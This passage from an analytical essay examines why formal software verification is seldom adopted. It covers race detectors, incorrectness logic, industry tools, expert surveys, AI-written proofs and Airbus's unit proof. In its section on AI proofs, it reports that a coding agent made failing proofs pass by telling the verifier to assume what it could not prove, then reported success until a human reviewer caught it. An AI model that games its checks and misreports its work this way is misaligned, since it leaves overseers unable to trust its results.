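Work on RacerD began in early 2016 with the goal of proving that no races could occur. O'Hearn describes a plan to prove hundreds of thousands of classes, the units that make up a Java program, free of races and to keep them proved as the code changed. Blackshear, Gorogiannis and colleagues (2018) write in *RacerD* that they expected to need about two years for a proof of concept and more time to make the tool pleasant to use.

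Late in 2016, engineers on Facebook's Android app heard about the project and asked for help. They were about to run parts of the News Feed on several threads, using hundreds of classes that their colleagues had written for a single thread. Together with the researchers, they drew up requirements for a first product. It had to report races that developers would act on, follow long chains of function calls, and check a change to a codebase of millions of lines within 15 minutes. It could not require programmers to write down which lock protected which data. It had to handle simple, common uses of locks accurately, but it did not have to handle intricate ones or find every race.

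The researchers accepted these terms. Blackshear and colleagues write that their earlier "idealized goal" might have taken several years, whereas finding many data races quickly would help people now.

Proving the absence of races is hard partly because threads can interleave in so many ways. Two threads of 40 instructions each can interleave in about 10<sup>23</sup> ways, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need more than 3.4 million years to check them all. RacerD summarises what each method (a function belonging to a class) reads and writes and which locks it holds, then looks for conflicting pairs of summaries, so it doesn't examine any interleavings. This approach is a standard idea from work on proofs, and it does not by itself make a tool unsound.

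The unsoundness comes from further shortcuts. RacerD generally looks for conflicts only between accesses written the same way in the source code, so it can miss a race in which two different names refer to the same memory. It also misses races between accesses protected by different locks. InfoQ (2018) lists these among five kinds of race that RacerD misses, and attributes the omissions to the goal of reducing false positives.

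The team tried to recover some of what it had given up. Sam Blackshear added an analysis for objects that escape from the method that created them, and Nikos Gorogiannis added one for different names that refer to the same memory. Both additions produced too many false positives, and neither went into production.

The documented reasons for abandoning the proof are therefore that the engineers needed help soon and that the available ways of missing fewer races produced too many false reports. Nobody on the team wrote that they dropped it because they could not count its benefits. A list of races may well have been easier to justify to the company than a proof still a year or more away, but that is an inference.

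### What the 2,500 fixes were

RacerD's best-known result is that Facebook's developers fixed more than 2,500 of the issues it reported. *A True Positives Theorem for a Static Race Detector* (Gorogiannis, O'Hearn and Sergey, 2018) describes all of these as data races, but the paper on RacerD itself is more precise. Some of the fixes changed how the program behaved to avoid a race. Others only added annotations recording which thread a piece of code was supposed to run on, which can be useful but does not remove a race. There were at least hundreds of each kind.

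The team also tried to estimate how many reports were false. Developers immediately fixed 50% of RacerD's reports. They left 30% of the reports from another Facebook analysis unfixed, although it had no false positives in theory, so developers evidently didn't fix every true report. Blackshear and colleagues subtracted this 30% from the 50% of RacerD's reports that were not fixed immediately and guessed that about 20% of its reports were false. They suspected the real figure was lower, because RacerD often found races caused by somebody else's code.

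The result depends on the assumptions. If developers fix 70% of true reports and no false ones, a fix rate of 50% implies that 71% of the reports are true and 29% are false. Blackshear and colleagues call the share of false reports unmeasurable for practical purposes anyway, because programmers sometimes could not decide whether a report was true after hours of inspection.

In a year of use, Blackshear and colleagues learned of only three races that RacerD had missed in production, all because of programming errors in the tool that they then corrected. The tool's deliberate shortcuts had caused no confirmed misses. This surprised the team, who pointed out that other races might have occurred without anyone noticing. A race can depend on a rare coincidence of timing, so the absence of complaints is weak evidence, for the same reasons that a quiet year after a proof is.

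### A theorem about the reports

RacerD gave developers few false reports, and its designers wanted to know why. RacerD was not sound, so an ordinary soundness theorem could not explain this, and Gorogiannis and colleagues looked for a theorem about false positives instead. Their True Positives Theorem states that, under certain assumptions, an idealised version of the analysis reports only races that can occur.

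The theorem applies to a simplified language, and its main assumption is that the program chooses each branch of an `if` at random. RacerD likewise considers both branches of every `if` and ignores the condition, so it may report a race that can't happen in the real program. Suppose one method writes to a field only while the app is loading, and another reads it only when loading has finished. If the program really keeps these periods apart, the two accesses never race, and a report that they do would be a false positive. In the simplified language the two accesses can happen together, so the same report is true.

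The assumption has some basis in Facebook's code, though it may look chosen to make the theorem true. The Android engineers had told the team that the great majority of product code used simple locking that did not depend on such conditions. In that code, replacing conditions with random choices changes little. The theorem also excludes recursion, in which a function calls itself, because a recursive call that never ended would make any later race unreachable.

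The theorem is false for RacerD. Gorogiannis and colleagues proved it for a modified design called RacerDX, and their implementation produced 10–57% fewer reports than RacerD on their test programs. They argue that RacerDX would still have found thousands of bugs if Facebook had used it from the start. If the number of fixes had fallen in the same proportion, between about 1,100 and 2,250 of the 2,500 would remain, which roughly supports their claim. But Facebook kept RacerD. To switch, it would have needed confidence that few of the lost reports were real races.

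RacerD's developers used the True Positives Theorem as a guide when choosing new features, including one that made the tool less sound but reduced false positives. According to Gorogiannis and colleagues, the theorem also guided work on new analyzers at Facebook. It helps the Android engineers judge how far to trust a list of bugs, whereas the proof the team first planned would have established something about the app itself.

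### Incorrectness logic

In *Incorrectness Logic* (2020), O'Hearn developed a general theory of this kind of reasoning. The theory mirrors Hoare logic (1969), the standard system for proving programs correct. In *Program analysis* (2024), Bruni and Gori compare the two on a tiny program, here called c, that sets y to 42 if x is even.

A Hoare triple {P} c {Q} means that whenever c starts in a state satisfying P and finishes, the final state satisfies Q. An incorrectness triple [P] c [Q] means that c can reach every state satisfying Q from some starting state satisfying P. If post(c, P) is the set of states that c can reach from P, then

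{P} c {Q} holds when post(c, P) ⊆ Q, and

[P] c [Q] holds when Q ⊆ post(c, P).

| P (before) | Q (after) | {P} c {Q} | [P] c [Q] |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = 0 | y = 42 and x is even | False: if x = 1, y stays 0 | True: c can reach every such state |
| y = 0 and x is even | y = 42 | True: c always sets y to 42 | False: c cannot reach y = 42 with x = 1 |

To find bugs, O'Hearn labels the result *ok* for a normal finish and *er* for an error. For the faulty version of `before`, one can show that starting from any array and any x, the program can reach the error "x is the first number and i = 0". This proves that the bug is real. The proof examines only one path through the function and can ignore the paths where x is absent or comes later.

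A Hoare proof that `before` stays in bounds has to cover all those paths. It can omit details along each of them, such as the exact value of i, as long as it keeps the fact that i − 1 is in range. Incorrectness logic must keep the details but may drop paths, which can make an analysis much faster. O'Hearn's 2023 slides give figures for Pulse, a newer engine within Infer, on a C++ program with hundreds of thousands of lines. Limiting Pulse to 20 alternative cases instead of 50 made it 2.75 times as fast, and it still found 97% of the issues. The lost 3% are false negatives, but dropping cases does not make any of the remaining reports false, whereas a verifier that skipped the same cases would no longer have a proof.

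An incorrectness triple can also disprove a Hoare triple, by showing that the program can go from a starting state the Hoare triple allows to a state it forbids. But an incorrectness triple alone gives limited information about how serious the bug is. In the table's first row, the starting condition y = 0 includes odd values of x, for which nothing of interest happens. Similarly, a proved bug could depend on a starting state that never arises in use.

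*Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic* (Le, Raad and colleagues, 2022) presents Pulse-X, an analyzer built on this foundation, and reports 15 new bugs. The slides *Incorrectness Logic for Scalable Bug Detection* add that Meta deployed Pulse-X and that its fix rate was at least comparable to Infer's. Its makers offered the fix rate as evidence of its value even though every report was backed by a theorem.

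The clearest sign that measurement influenced this line of work is O'Hearn's own account of what he wants from verification. In *Formal Reasoning*, he complains that proofs of full correctness demand a large investment before they bring any benefit. He would like "pay as you go" verification, in which a little more human effort brings a corresponding "(measurable) impact". He clearly wants benefits that people can measure, but he is also complaining about effort and delay, and he might have done so even if the benefits of a proof were easy to count.

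### ESC/Java and Static Driver Verifier

Other groups had made similar compromises before Facebook. ESC/Java, from Compaq's research laboratory in California, used an automatic theorem prover to look for errors such as null pointers and out-of-bounds array positions. Programmers helped it by adding annotations to their code, such as one stating that a search function returns a valid position or −1. It used the techniques of a verifier, but its makers deliberately made it unsound. For example, it normally examined only the beginning of a loop's execution.

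Cormac Flanagan, Rustan Leino and their co-authors defended this choice in their 2002 paper on the tool. They argued that its competitors, testing and code review, were not sound either, and that the checker was a success if it found enough errors to justify the effort of running it and studying its output. By that standard, a tool's value depends on the errors it finds, not on any assurance about the rest of the program. Coverity's founders, who also gave up soundness, ran their business on much the same principle.

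ESC/Java still required more work than a pure bug finder, and developers of later tools blamed its annotations for limiting its acceptance. Other researchers developed it into ESC/Java2, then replaced that with OpenJML, which supports fuller verification of Java programs.

Microsoft's SLAM project, which began around 2000, checked whether drivers, the programs that let Windows control devices such as printers, followed rules for using the operating system. One rule is that a driver must not release a lock it does not hold. SLAM replaced the driver with a simplified program whose variables were all true or false, and searched that program for violations. When it found one, it checked whether the original driver could behave that way. If not, it added detail to the simplified program and searched again. This process could end in a proof that the driver followed the rule, a real violation or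 no answer. In 2002 Bill Gates told hardware makers that the company was building tools that could prove things about drivers and so guarantee their reliability.

Microsoft turned SLAM into Static Driver Verifier and gave it to outside driver developers. Calcagno and colleagues note that it assumed memory safety and ignored concurrency, so its proofs held only for an idealised driver. It was still much closer to a verifier than Infer, whose results appeared as comments in code review. It also had a rare advantage among such tools, because Microsoft's certification programme for Windows Server drivers came to require a log of its results. Developers therefore had a use for a run that found nothing.

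Microsoft nonetheless removed Static Driver Verifier from its driver development kit for the 2024 version of Windows 11 and made CodeQL its main tool for analysing driver code. CodeQL searches a program for patterns that suggest known kinds of mistake, so Microsoft replaced a verifier with a bug finder. The replacement is consistent with a preference for findings, but it could equally reflect the cost of maintaining an old tool or a wish to use one analyzer across the company.

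### SAGE and Polyspace

Microsoft's SAGE used techniques from verification but initially offered no proof. It ran a program on an ordinary input, such as an image file, and recorded the condition at every branch. It then reversed one condition and used a solver to find an input that would take the other branch. For instance, if `before` ran on 4, 7, 9 with x = 9, one recorded condition would be that the first number differs from x. Reversing that condition would yield an input in which x comes first, which triggers the fault.

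Patrice Godefroid, Michael Levin and David Molnar reported in 2012 that SAGE had found roughly a third of the bugs that file fuzzing discovered during the development of Windows 7. Because file fuzzing finds only some kinds of bug, this is not a third of all Windows 7 bugs, though people sometimes repeat it that way. The figure is still impressive because Microsoft usually ran SAGE last, after the other tools had missed these bugs.

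Researchers later extended SAGE's techniques towards proof. If a tool explores every path through a program and checks each one completely, it has verified the program. Maria Christakis and Godefroid came close to this in 2015 for the part of Windows that reads animated cursors, though their result depended on several assumptions. That result never became nearly as well known as the Windows 7 figure. Microsoft offered SAGE to customers as part of a cloud testing service, which it closed in 2020.

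Polyspace is the main exception to the pattern, because its owner kept the verifier and added a bug finder alongside it. A French company founded in 1999 first sold it to makers of embedded software, the programs inside products such as cars and aircraft. MathWorks, an American software company, bought Polyspace in 2007. The verifier, now called Polyspace Code Prover, colours operations in the source code. Green means it has proved the operation free of certain errors, red means the operation will fail, grey means the program cannot reach it, and orange means the verifier could not establish any of these.

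MathWorks added Polyspace Bug Finder in 2013. It runs faster than Code Prover and looks for more kinds of defect, but when it reports none, that doesn't prove the code has none. The company recommends using Bug Finder early and often, and Code Prover when a customer needs proof. In 2026 MathWorks sells both. Code Prover's colours may have helped it survive, since a manager can count green operations. But many of its customers must satisfy safety standards, and they might have bought it without the colours.

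### Tools that left no account

Nearly all this evidence comes from people whose tools succeeded, and who had reasons to describe each compromise as wise. Teams that insisted on proof and lost their funding, or gave up proof and failed anyway, are less likely to have published their reasons. The published accounts therefore cannot show how often dropping soundness helped.

Chord, a race detector for Java from 2006, used methods that were meant to be sound except for certain features of the language. In 2018, Blackshear and colleagues wanted to compare RacerD with similar tools and asked an online group of 383 people interested in the field for suggestions. Nobody replied, and Chord was the only publicly available tool they could find. Its developers had stopped maintaining it, so the comparison was possible only because another research group had recently got a version to work.

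Chord gave 30 warnings on a program for downloading web pages, of which 6 were true. RacerD gave 9, all true, including the same 6. Chord had missed the other 3 races, although it was meant to be sound. Across eight programs, RacerD reported at most a third as many warnings as Chord and ran far faster. Blackshear and colleagues checked the warnings by hand for only two of the programs, so they could not establish how many true races either tool had missed in the other six.

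They also compared the tools by warnings per minute, which they considered important in deciding whether a company should deploy an analysis. On a web crawler, for example, RacerD gave 49 warnings in 1.5 seconds, or about 2,000 per minute, while Chord gave 152 in nearly five minutes, or about 32 per minute. This measure is a sensible way to allocate computer time among bug finders, but a verifier that proved a program free of races would score zero, however quickly it finished.

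## Visibility, cost and demand as explanations of adoption

Cost or demand, rather than visibility, may have decided which tools spread. Proofs may cost too much, or companies may gain so little from fewer bugs that they would refuse a proof at almost any price. Each of these explanations fits much of the history of Infer and RacerD, so that history alone cannot show whether visibility, cost or demand was decisive.

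### Why a company might refuse a proof

The yearly benefit of a proof is r × c × L, as before: the number of serious failures without it, times the share that the theorem rules out, times the average loss per failure. Let K be the yearly cost of the proof, including the work of writing the specification and repairing the proof when the code changes. Let v be the share of the benefit that the company credits to the proof. The company buys it if

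v × r × c × L > K.

If cost is the obstacle, K is high. If demand is the obstacle, r × c × L is low because failures are rare or do the company little harm. In both cases the company is right to refuse the proof. If visibility is the obstacle, the proof is worth more than it costs, but the company refuses it because v is so small.

An obvious way to test whether cost or visibility is the obstacle is to see whether proofs spread once they become cheaper. They should spread without any new way to measure their benefit if the obstacle is cost, but not if it is visibility. The invented figures below, in which the price of a proof falls from $300,000 to $15,000 a year, show that this test is only partly reliable.

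| Obstacle | Actual benefit | Benefit the company credits | Buys at $300,000? | Buys at $15,000? | Buys at $300,000 once it can measure the benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $200,000 | $200,000 | No | Yes | No |
| Demand | $10,000 | $10,000 | No | No | No |
| Visibility, v = 10% | $400,000 | $40,000 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Visibility, v = 2% | $400,000 | $8,000 | No | No | Yes |

The spread of cheap proofs would not refute the visibility claim, because a company that gives proof a tenth of the credit it deserves will still buy it once the price is low enough. If cheap proofs failed to spread, low demand could be the reason, rather than poor visibility. A better test is to keep the price the same and give the company a measure of the benefit that the company trusts, which changes its decision only if visibility was the obstacle.

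### What specialists report

Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025), in *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, interviewed 30 people who prove programs correct with tools such as Dafny. They excluded one interviewee who had too little experience and analysed the other 29. In each interview, which lasted about an hour, they asked about a time the person had applied verification successfully.

Twelve of the 29 interviewees described finding bugs in a program or its specification as a success. Brugger and colleagues consider this the most significant sign of success apart from the guarantees themselves. It is the best support for the visibility claim in the interviews, because these people understand proofs far better than most managers do and many still pointed to bugs. However, the researchers had asked for an event, and a proof that succeeds without finding anything gives an interviewee little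 to describe. They acknowledge that interviewees may rely too much on memorable examples. Finding a bug is also a real benefit, so the twelve were not necessarily undervaluing proof.

Other answers concern cost. Ten interviewees weighed cost against benefit when discussing what holds verification back, and one called it "ridiculously expensive". Nineteen said verification takes a lot of expertise, and twelve mentioned the problem of maintaining proofs as software changes. Only six said it was difficult to persuade non-experts that verification is valuable. But fifteen found it hard to communicate with non-experts at all, and a common remedy was to show them a concrete example, such as a counterexample. These counts cover only what people brought up in a fairly open conversation, so the other 23 did not necessarily think persuasion was easy.

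The most common criterion for deciding when verification is useful, named by 22 interviewees, was how critical the software is. This counts against a strong version of the visibility claim, that companies buy only what they can see working. Failures of critical software are often rare and severe, so a year without one is little evidence that a proof worked. If the claim were true, proof should do worst in critical software. Yet experts commenting in a survey, described below, name aerospace, railways and nuclear power among the few industries where formal methods have succeeded. Regulators may be part of the reason, but a large enough L can evidently make up for a small v.

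Few of the people Brugger and colleagues interviewed were likely to have decided against buying a verifier. Twenty-one of the original 30 worked in the academic or public sector, and 17 helped develop tools they used. Although nearly all the interviews covered industrial projects, such people know much more about how much work a proof takes than about why a manager rejected one.

The experts in the larger survey had a similar bias. Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, in *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, invited 170 prominent figures in the field and received 130 replies. One question asked what limits wider adoption in industry and allowed up to 12 of 18 answers. Some of the answers bear on cost, demand or visibility:

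| Limiting factor | Experts who chose it | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers lack training | 71.5% | Cost |
| Formal methods have a steep learning curve | 63.8% | Cost |
| Managers are not aware of formal methods | 57.7% | Ignorance, which a better measure might not cure |
| Many companies pay too little attention to quality and security | 56.2% | Demand, or visibility |
| Benefits are not marketed enough | 36.9% | Visibility |
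| Too costly, with no perceived immediate added value | 26.9% | Cost and visibility together |
| Other approaches to quality work better | 13.1% | Demand for proof in particular |

The list did not include "the benefits are hard to measure" as an answer, so the survey cannot show how many experts would have chosen it. The answer about cost also combined two explanations, so an expert who thought proofs were expensive but obviously valuable had no good way to say so.

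Asked whether formal methods repay their cost, 58.5% of respondents said they do in the medium and long term, 15.4% said they do immediately, and only 2.3% saw no return. One respondent made the visibility claim directly, commenting that "a clear problem is that the benefits cannot be quantified clearly". The comment also fits the demand explanation, because Garavel and colleagues connect it with another remark, that companies "get away with the consequences of their bad development". If customers bear the losses, a company may find its own benefit small even if it can measure it perfectly.

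The experts also thought formal methods were most likely to be useful for generating test cases, which 77.7% chose, while 45.4% chose certifying that the final code is correct. Managers can count test cases, but Garavel and colleagues point out that testing often takes more than half of a development budget, so the prospect of saving money also makes this use attractive.

Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2018), in *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, surveyed 216 researchers and practitioners. Respondents intended to use formal methods more than they had in the past, which suggested that they found the methods useful, but they rated them poorly for ease of use. These results point to a simpler explanation, that the effort of using formal methods limits their adoption. Effort can matter even when the analysis stays the same, as when Infer's fix rate jumped after its reports moved into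 code review. However, the survey is limited evidence on whether other people can see the value of formal methods, because its respondents already wanted to use them.

### What buyers told a seller

Mike Dodds of Galois has talked to buyers on many sales calls, most of which ended without a project. He thinks engineers are mostly rational about costs and benefits, and he doubts that they ignore formal methods out of conservatism or lack of awareness. His doubt deserves some weight because his firm sells proofs and has a reason to prefer that explanation.

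Part of Dodds's argument is that proof projects give the client little until the end. In a typical project, the team writes definitions, then proves lemmas (intermediate results), and only then proves the main theorem, while the client pays throughout. A client who asks what a given schedule and budget would buy may learn that it covers only some definitions. Dodds then suggests four times as much time and eight times as much money, and the client usually doesn't call back. Testing gives useful results from the start, because a few tests find a few bugs and a few more tests probably find a few more.

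He also finds that many clients do not want more correctness. They have "priced in" bugs, accepting their cost as part of doing business, or have designed their systems to survive them. A colleague of his heard a similar view even from a leader at a company that makes high-assurance systems. The leader thought that the company's process worked well and that its product was already more reliable and secure than its competitors'. Neither quality won or lost sales. A new tool would therefore bring training costs and delays with no benefit.

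Finally, proof competes with cheaper methods. If a client has hardly any tests, writing some is usually a better use of the money than a proof. LibCrypto was important enough to justify a proof on top of years of audits, but few components are. The cost of a proof is also hard to predict, since a few awkward lines of code can account for most of the effort.

Much of this competes with the visibility claim. Even a client who could see exactly which failures a finished proof would prevent might refuse to pay for two years before receiving it, because her budget might be cut or the product might change. A client with no test suite would still do better to write tests than to buy a proof. If a system recovers from a crash without losing anything, L is small and the client is right not to care.

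Dodds gives finding some bugs and giving the client confidence in a small component as examples of an early benefit that would persuade a client to continue. A team that verifies one function at a time may have ruled out several serious faults by the middle of a project, but the client will notice the bugs that tests found before the faults that proofs ruled out.

The high-assurance company is a harder case. Its leader may have been right that the product was reliable enough, but if serious failures are rare, a good record is weak evidence of reliability, with or without a proof. Customers also cannot easily compare the reliability of two products that seldom fail, which may be why reliability did not affect sales. Demand at this company could therefore have been low because its customers could not easily see reliability, or because they cared more about price. It is unclear from the conversation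 which explanation is right, although the same leader did care about compliance testing, which the company needed in order to sell the product and for which its engineers were writing millions of tests by hand.

### A cheaper method that also finds bugs

Design verification avoids much of the work of proof and still finds bugs that people can see. It checks the plan of a system instead of its code. The user describes the design in a specification language such as TLA+, and a program called a model checker searches the states that the design can reach. The user doesn't have to write a proof, and if the design is wrong, the model checker gives a counterexample. Engineers at AWS used this method to find critical bugs that took 35 steps to reproduce.

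Wayne reports that design verification remains uncommon because "people just don't see the point". If high cost or invisible benefits fully explained low adoption, it should have become common. Programmers tend to distrust descriptions that are not code, and they assume their diagrams and tests are good enough. Wayne admits he has no good explanation beyond general conservatism. He teaches these methods for a living, and his essay is based on his own experience, not a count of users.

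The case still suggests that making verification cheaper and its findings visible may not be enough for adoption. But a counterexample in a design is less persuasive than a crash in a product, because it shows that the system would fail if built that way, and a sceptic can reply that the programmers would have noticed the flaw in time.

Earlier drops in the cost of proofs about code were too small to test whether cost explains adoption. By Wayne's figures, the seL4 team verified the equivalent of about two lines of code a day. The IronFleet team, using better automatic solvers, managed about four, or 5,000 lines in 3.7 person-years. Even at twice the speed, full proof was still far too expensive for ordinary software. AI systems have since reduced the labour of writing proofs by much more.

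### Proofs written by AI systems

Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, tested a general programming agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, on Iris, a separation-logic framework for proving properties of programs whose parts run at the same time. An expert can need hours or days to prove one of Iris's harder lemmas. They deleted the human proofs, kept the statements, and let the agent try again whenever the proof checker rejected an attempt. The agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in the four core modules in about 380 hours of model time, an average of 321 seconds each. It also proved 72 lemmas that did not yet have proofs in a version of Iris for Lean, another proof language.

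This removes much of the labour of finding proofs, but experts had already chosen the definitions and broken the problem into lemmas. Agents do less well when they have to organise more of the work. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave agents the specifications for 43 software projects and asked them to write both the code and the proofs. The best agent completed 27. Every agent failed on the same ten projects, even when the researchers supplied working code and asked only for the proofs.

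The clearest comparison with human labour comes from secunet, a German security company. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how agents wrote cryptographic and network software in SPARK, a language with its own verifier. For one encryption scheme, a junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, to write a comparable program and prove it free of run-time errors such as out-of-bounds access. With the agent, a person spent about six hours supervising, one-fortieth of the time. When review and preparing the agent's instructions are included, the human time was still about 20 times shorter. Philipp calls this single comparison illustrative only.

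Charges for using the models vary widely. *VERITAS* (2026) reports less than one cent per theorem on a benchmark of 244 theorems. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) cites a reported average of $12.60 per problem for another system, more than a thousand times as much. It applies that average to the 70,000 to 140,000 proof goals in seL4 and describes the resulting cost, roughly $0.9 million to $1.8 million, as prohibitive. None of these figures is the price of verifying a typical commercial program.

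The rest of K has probably fallen less, because somebody still has to decide what the program should do and check that the specification matches. One of Brugger and colleagues' interviewees already considered this the bottleneck. In the secunet project, an agent swapped two fields in the calculation of encryption keys. The verifier accepted every proof because nobody had specified the order of the fields, and the mistake became apparent only when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with another program. An agent also made failing proofs pass by telling the verifier to assume what it could not prove, and then reported success. A human reviewer caught this. *ProofCoder* (2026) still describes proof with interactive tools as expensive, partly because changes to a program can invalidate its proofs.

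Suppose finding proofs accounts for half of K and becomes 40 times cheaper, while everything else costs the same. K then falls by only 49%. A company that refused proofs at the old price might still refuse them at the new one, and an observer who looked only at the cost of finding proofs could wrongly conclude that cost had never been the obstacle.

AI has also made the output of proof easier to count without making its benefit easier to see. In the secunet project, the verifier accepted 49,280 proof obligations. This number measures the amount of checking, much as lines of code measure the amount of programming, and a client can't infer from it how many failures the proofs prevented. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) points out that a proof checker either accepts or rejects a proof, and that every accepted proof certifies its program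 equally well. The paper therefore compares proof systems by how many proofs they complete and at what cost. This is a sensible way to choose a system, but it doesn't change v.

### How far the evidence separates them

This research shows that some proofs have become much cheaper, but not whether companies now verify more of their software. The secunet project shows that one company thought the method worth trying, though several of the project's programs are only prototypes. Nobody can tell whether cheaper proofs lead to wider adoption until somebody collects figures on industrial use.

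Even good figures would need careful interpretation, because AI systems affect more than the cost of proofs. They also find bugs, so proofs may become cheaper without becoming cheaper relative to bug-finding. And they write a great deal of code, which could increase the number of failures and therefore the demand for proofs. If verification spread under these conditions, cheaper proofs might explain only part of the increase.

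Cost is the best-supported explanation for why full proofs have been rare. Interviewees, survey respondents and a seller all describe it, and at a rate of a few lines of code a day, cost would have been enough to stop most companies even if they could have measured every benefit. Low demand is also well supported for the buyers Dodds met, though nobody knows how typical they are. The evidence that visibility changed a purchase is weaker, because none of these sources compares what a buyer thought a proof was worth with what it prevented. There is better evidence that visibility affects how people explain and sell verification, since specialists often turn to bugs and counterexamples to show its value.

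Visibility, v, may matter more as the cost of a proof, K, falls. A company should refuse a proof that costs more than the failures it would prevent, whatever the value of v. Once the proof is worth buying, whether the company buys it can depend on v.

A fair comparison would use components with the same expected loss and cost of proof but different failure rates. For example, one component might have a cheap failure every month and another a very expensive failure once a century. If companies mostly verified the components that fail monthly, neither cost nor expected benefit could explain the difference. Visibility could explain it, but so could managers expecting to leave before the expensive failure happens. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to show some of the managers a credible estimate of the benefit and see whether they changed their minds.

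## How the absence of bugs has been made visible

A manager can see what a proof prevented only if someone has found a credible way to estimate it. Avoided failures leave little to measure, so *Software is infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for verification by collecting industrial successes that come with figures. Most of these figures measure something other than avoided failures, such as a smaller testing bill, so they need careful reading.

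### Savings on an existing bill

Makers of aircraft software already pay heavily for evidence that it works, because a certification standard called DO-178 requires extensive reviews and tests. By 2018, verification, including these reviews and tests, made up about 70% of Airbus's development costs for such software, according to Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues in *Formalise to automate*. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of research on a verifier of that name, repeats estimates that certifying a complex system in the most critical class costs more than $25 million, and that developers of such systems produce 3–12 lines of code a day. The seL4 team's two lines a day looks less extreme compared with that rate, though the two figures may not cover the same work.

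Much of the money goes on unit tests, which check one function at a time. Airbus's engineers traditionally used informal pseudo-code to describe what each C function should do. Engineers then worked out test inputs and expected results by hand from this description, ran the tests on the same type of hardware as the aircraft uses, and had colleagues review the tests.

Since 2002, Airbus has replaced some of these tests with what it calls unit proof. An engineer writes the function's requirements as a contract, which states what must be true before the function runs and what the function must achieve. Once the function is written, a tool tries to prove that it fulfils the contract. Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues give the example of a function that reports whether a data transfer has finished. Its contract requires it to read a hardware status register exactly once and then return "busy", "error"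 or "OK", depending on two bits. The proof covers every value of the register, while a tester would try only a few.

Airbus first had to persuade the certification authorities to accept unit proof as an alternative to testing. The current version of the standard, DO-178C, came out in 2011 with a supplement that explicitly allows it. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, report that unit proof had replaced some tests on the A400M military aircraft and the A380 and A350 airliners. They say it took less effort overall, even counting extra work such as analysing the compiled code, partly because it made maintenance easier, but they don't say how much less.

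At Dassault-Aviation, which makes Falcon business jets, control engineers spent about a person-month on each software release checking by hand that abnormal inputs could not break certain assumptions. Setting up an automatic proof also took about a person-month, so it saved no time on the first release. After that, the model verifiers could rerun the proof themselves, which saved about a person-month per release. Over ten releases, the saving would be roughly nine person-months, provided no major change forced an expert to revise the setup.

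A saving like this changes the buying rule from the previous section. Let S be the yearly cost of the testing or review that a proof replaces. The company should now buy the proof if

v × r × c × L + S > K.

Even a company that gives the proof no credit for preventing failures (v = 0) will buy it if S is greater than K. This matters in aviation because the baseline rate r is low. Moy and Ledinot write that nobody had attributed a fatality to faulty implementation of software requirements since the standard's previous version appeared in 1992. An airline's accident record therefore could not show that unit proof had made anything safer, but a project could see from its accounts that it was spending fewer hours on testing.

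### What Airbus measured

Airbus aimed to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%. In 2018, Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues wrote that the company had not yet met this target. They were very confident of a 50% cut on the first two projects to use a new, more automated process, but admitted that "no definite productivity measures" existed.

A year later, *Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering* (Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues, 2019) described three new products. About 60 developers had worked on them, and they contained 3,315 C functions. Airbus had proved 98.5% of the functions and tested the rest, about 50. Engineers had to write loop invariants (conditions that hold on every round of a loop) for 10% of the functions and finish some proofs by hand for 2.3%. The projects kept to their schedules, and Airbus had made the process mandatory for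 new avionics software developed in-house. But the presentation still contains no cost figure.

Airbus is the best-known case of proof paying for itself, but while the amount of testing it replaced is well documented, there is little record of how much money it saved. Airbus's decision to make the process mandatory is probably better evidence, because the company could see its own accounts and had no need to impose a method that was losing it money. However, it may also have wanted all its projects to work the same way.

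Even an exact figure for the saving would measure only the difference in cost between two ways of producing evidence, and it would be just as large if unit proof missed more faults than the tests it replaced. Unit proof does miss some faults. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, point out that it can't detect errors that arise when one function is written with a wrong assumption about what another does. According to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), the proofs also assume that the program has no invalid pointers or arithmetic overflows. Airbus uses another verifier, Astrée, to check for these. Moy and Ledinot add that the errors found in systems already in use tend to be in the requirements, where a proof of the code is no help.

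The argument from savings also works only for companies that already spend money on testing. Dodds's clients with hardly any tests would save nothing by replacing them. Even in aviation, the cost of testing was not always enough to make companies consider replacing tests with proof. *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) reports that few businesses were considering proof as a replacement for low-level tests, because they perceived formal methods as costly. The paper proposes using proof to generate tests instead.

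### Proofs that allow faster programs

A proof can also make a risky improvement safe enough to release. Compilers, which translate source code into instructions for a processor, can rearrange a program to make it faster, but each rearrangement could introduce a bug. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the instructions it produces behave as the source code requires. According to Bernardi and colleagues, using CompCert improved the worst-case execution time (the longest a task can take) of an Airbus program by 12%. It also let Airbus skip an analysis, normally required for the most critical software, that traces the compiled code back to the source.

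Amazon Web Services has made similar use of proofs. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (2024) describes the program that decides, a billion times a second, whether to allow a customer's request. A mistake could expose customers' data or lock them out, so engineers had good reason to leave the old version alone. Over four years, they wrote a replacement in Dafny, proved properties of it, and compared its behaviour with the old program's on a huge number of real requests. Amazon deployed the replacement in 2024 without incident, and it ran three times as fast. In the same year, Amazon reported that new, formally verified routines for RSA, a widely used encryption and signature method, let its Graviton2 processors produce 33–94% more signatures per second, depending on the size of the key.

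Anyone can measure a speedup within minutes by running both versions, so it is much easier to show to a manager than an avoided failure. However, the proof did not itself make the program faster. A bolder company might have released the same code after ordinary testing, as most companies do with optimised code. The proof's contribution is whatever the engineers released that they would not have dared to release without it. Amazon's engineers give some evidence of this in a passage that Bernardi and colleagues quote, where they write that being able to check optimisations lets "naturally conservative distributed-systems engineers" make bolder design choices without increasing risk. This is still their own judgment about what would have happened otherwise, but it is a more modest one than an estimate of how many disasters a proof has averted.

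### Testing a verified compiler

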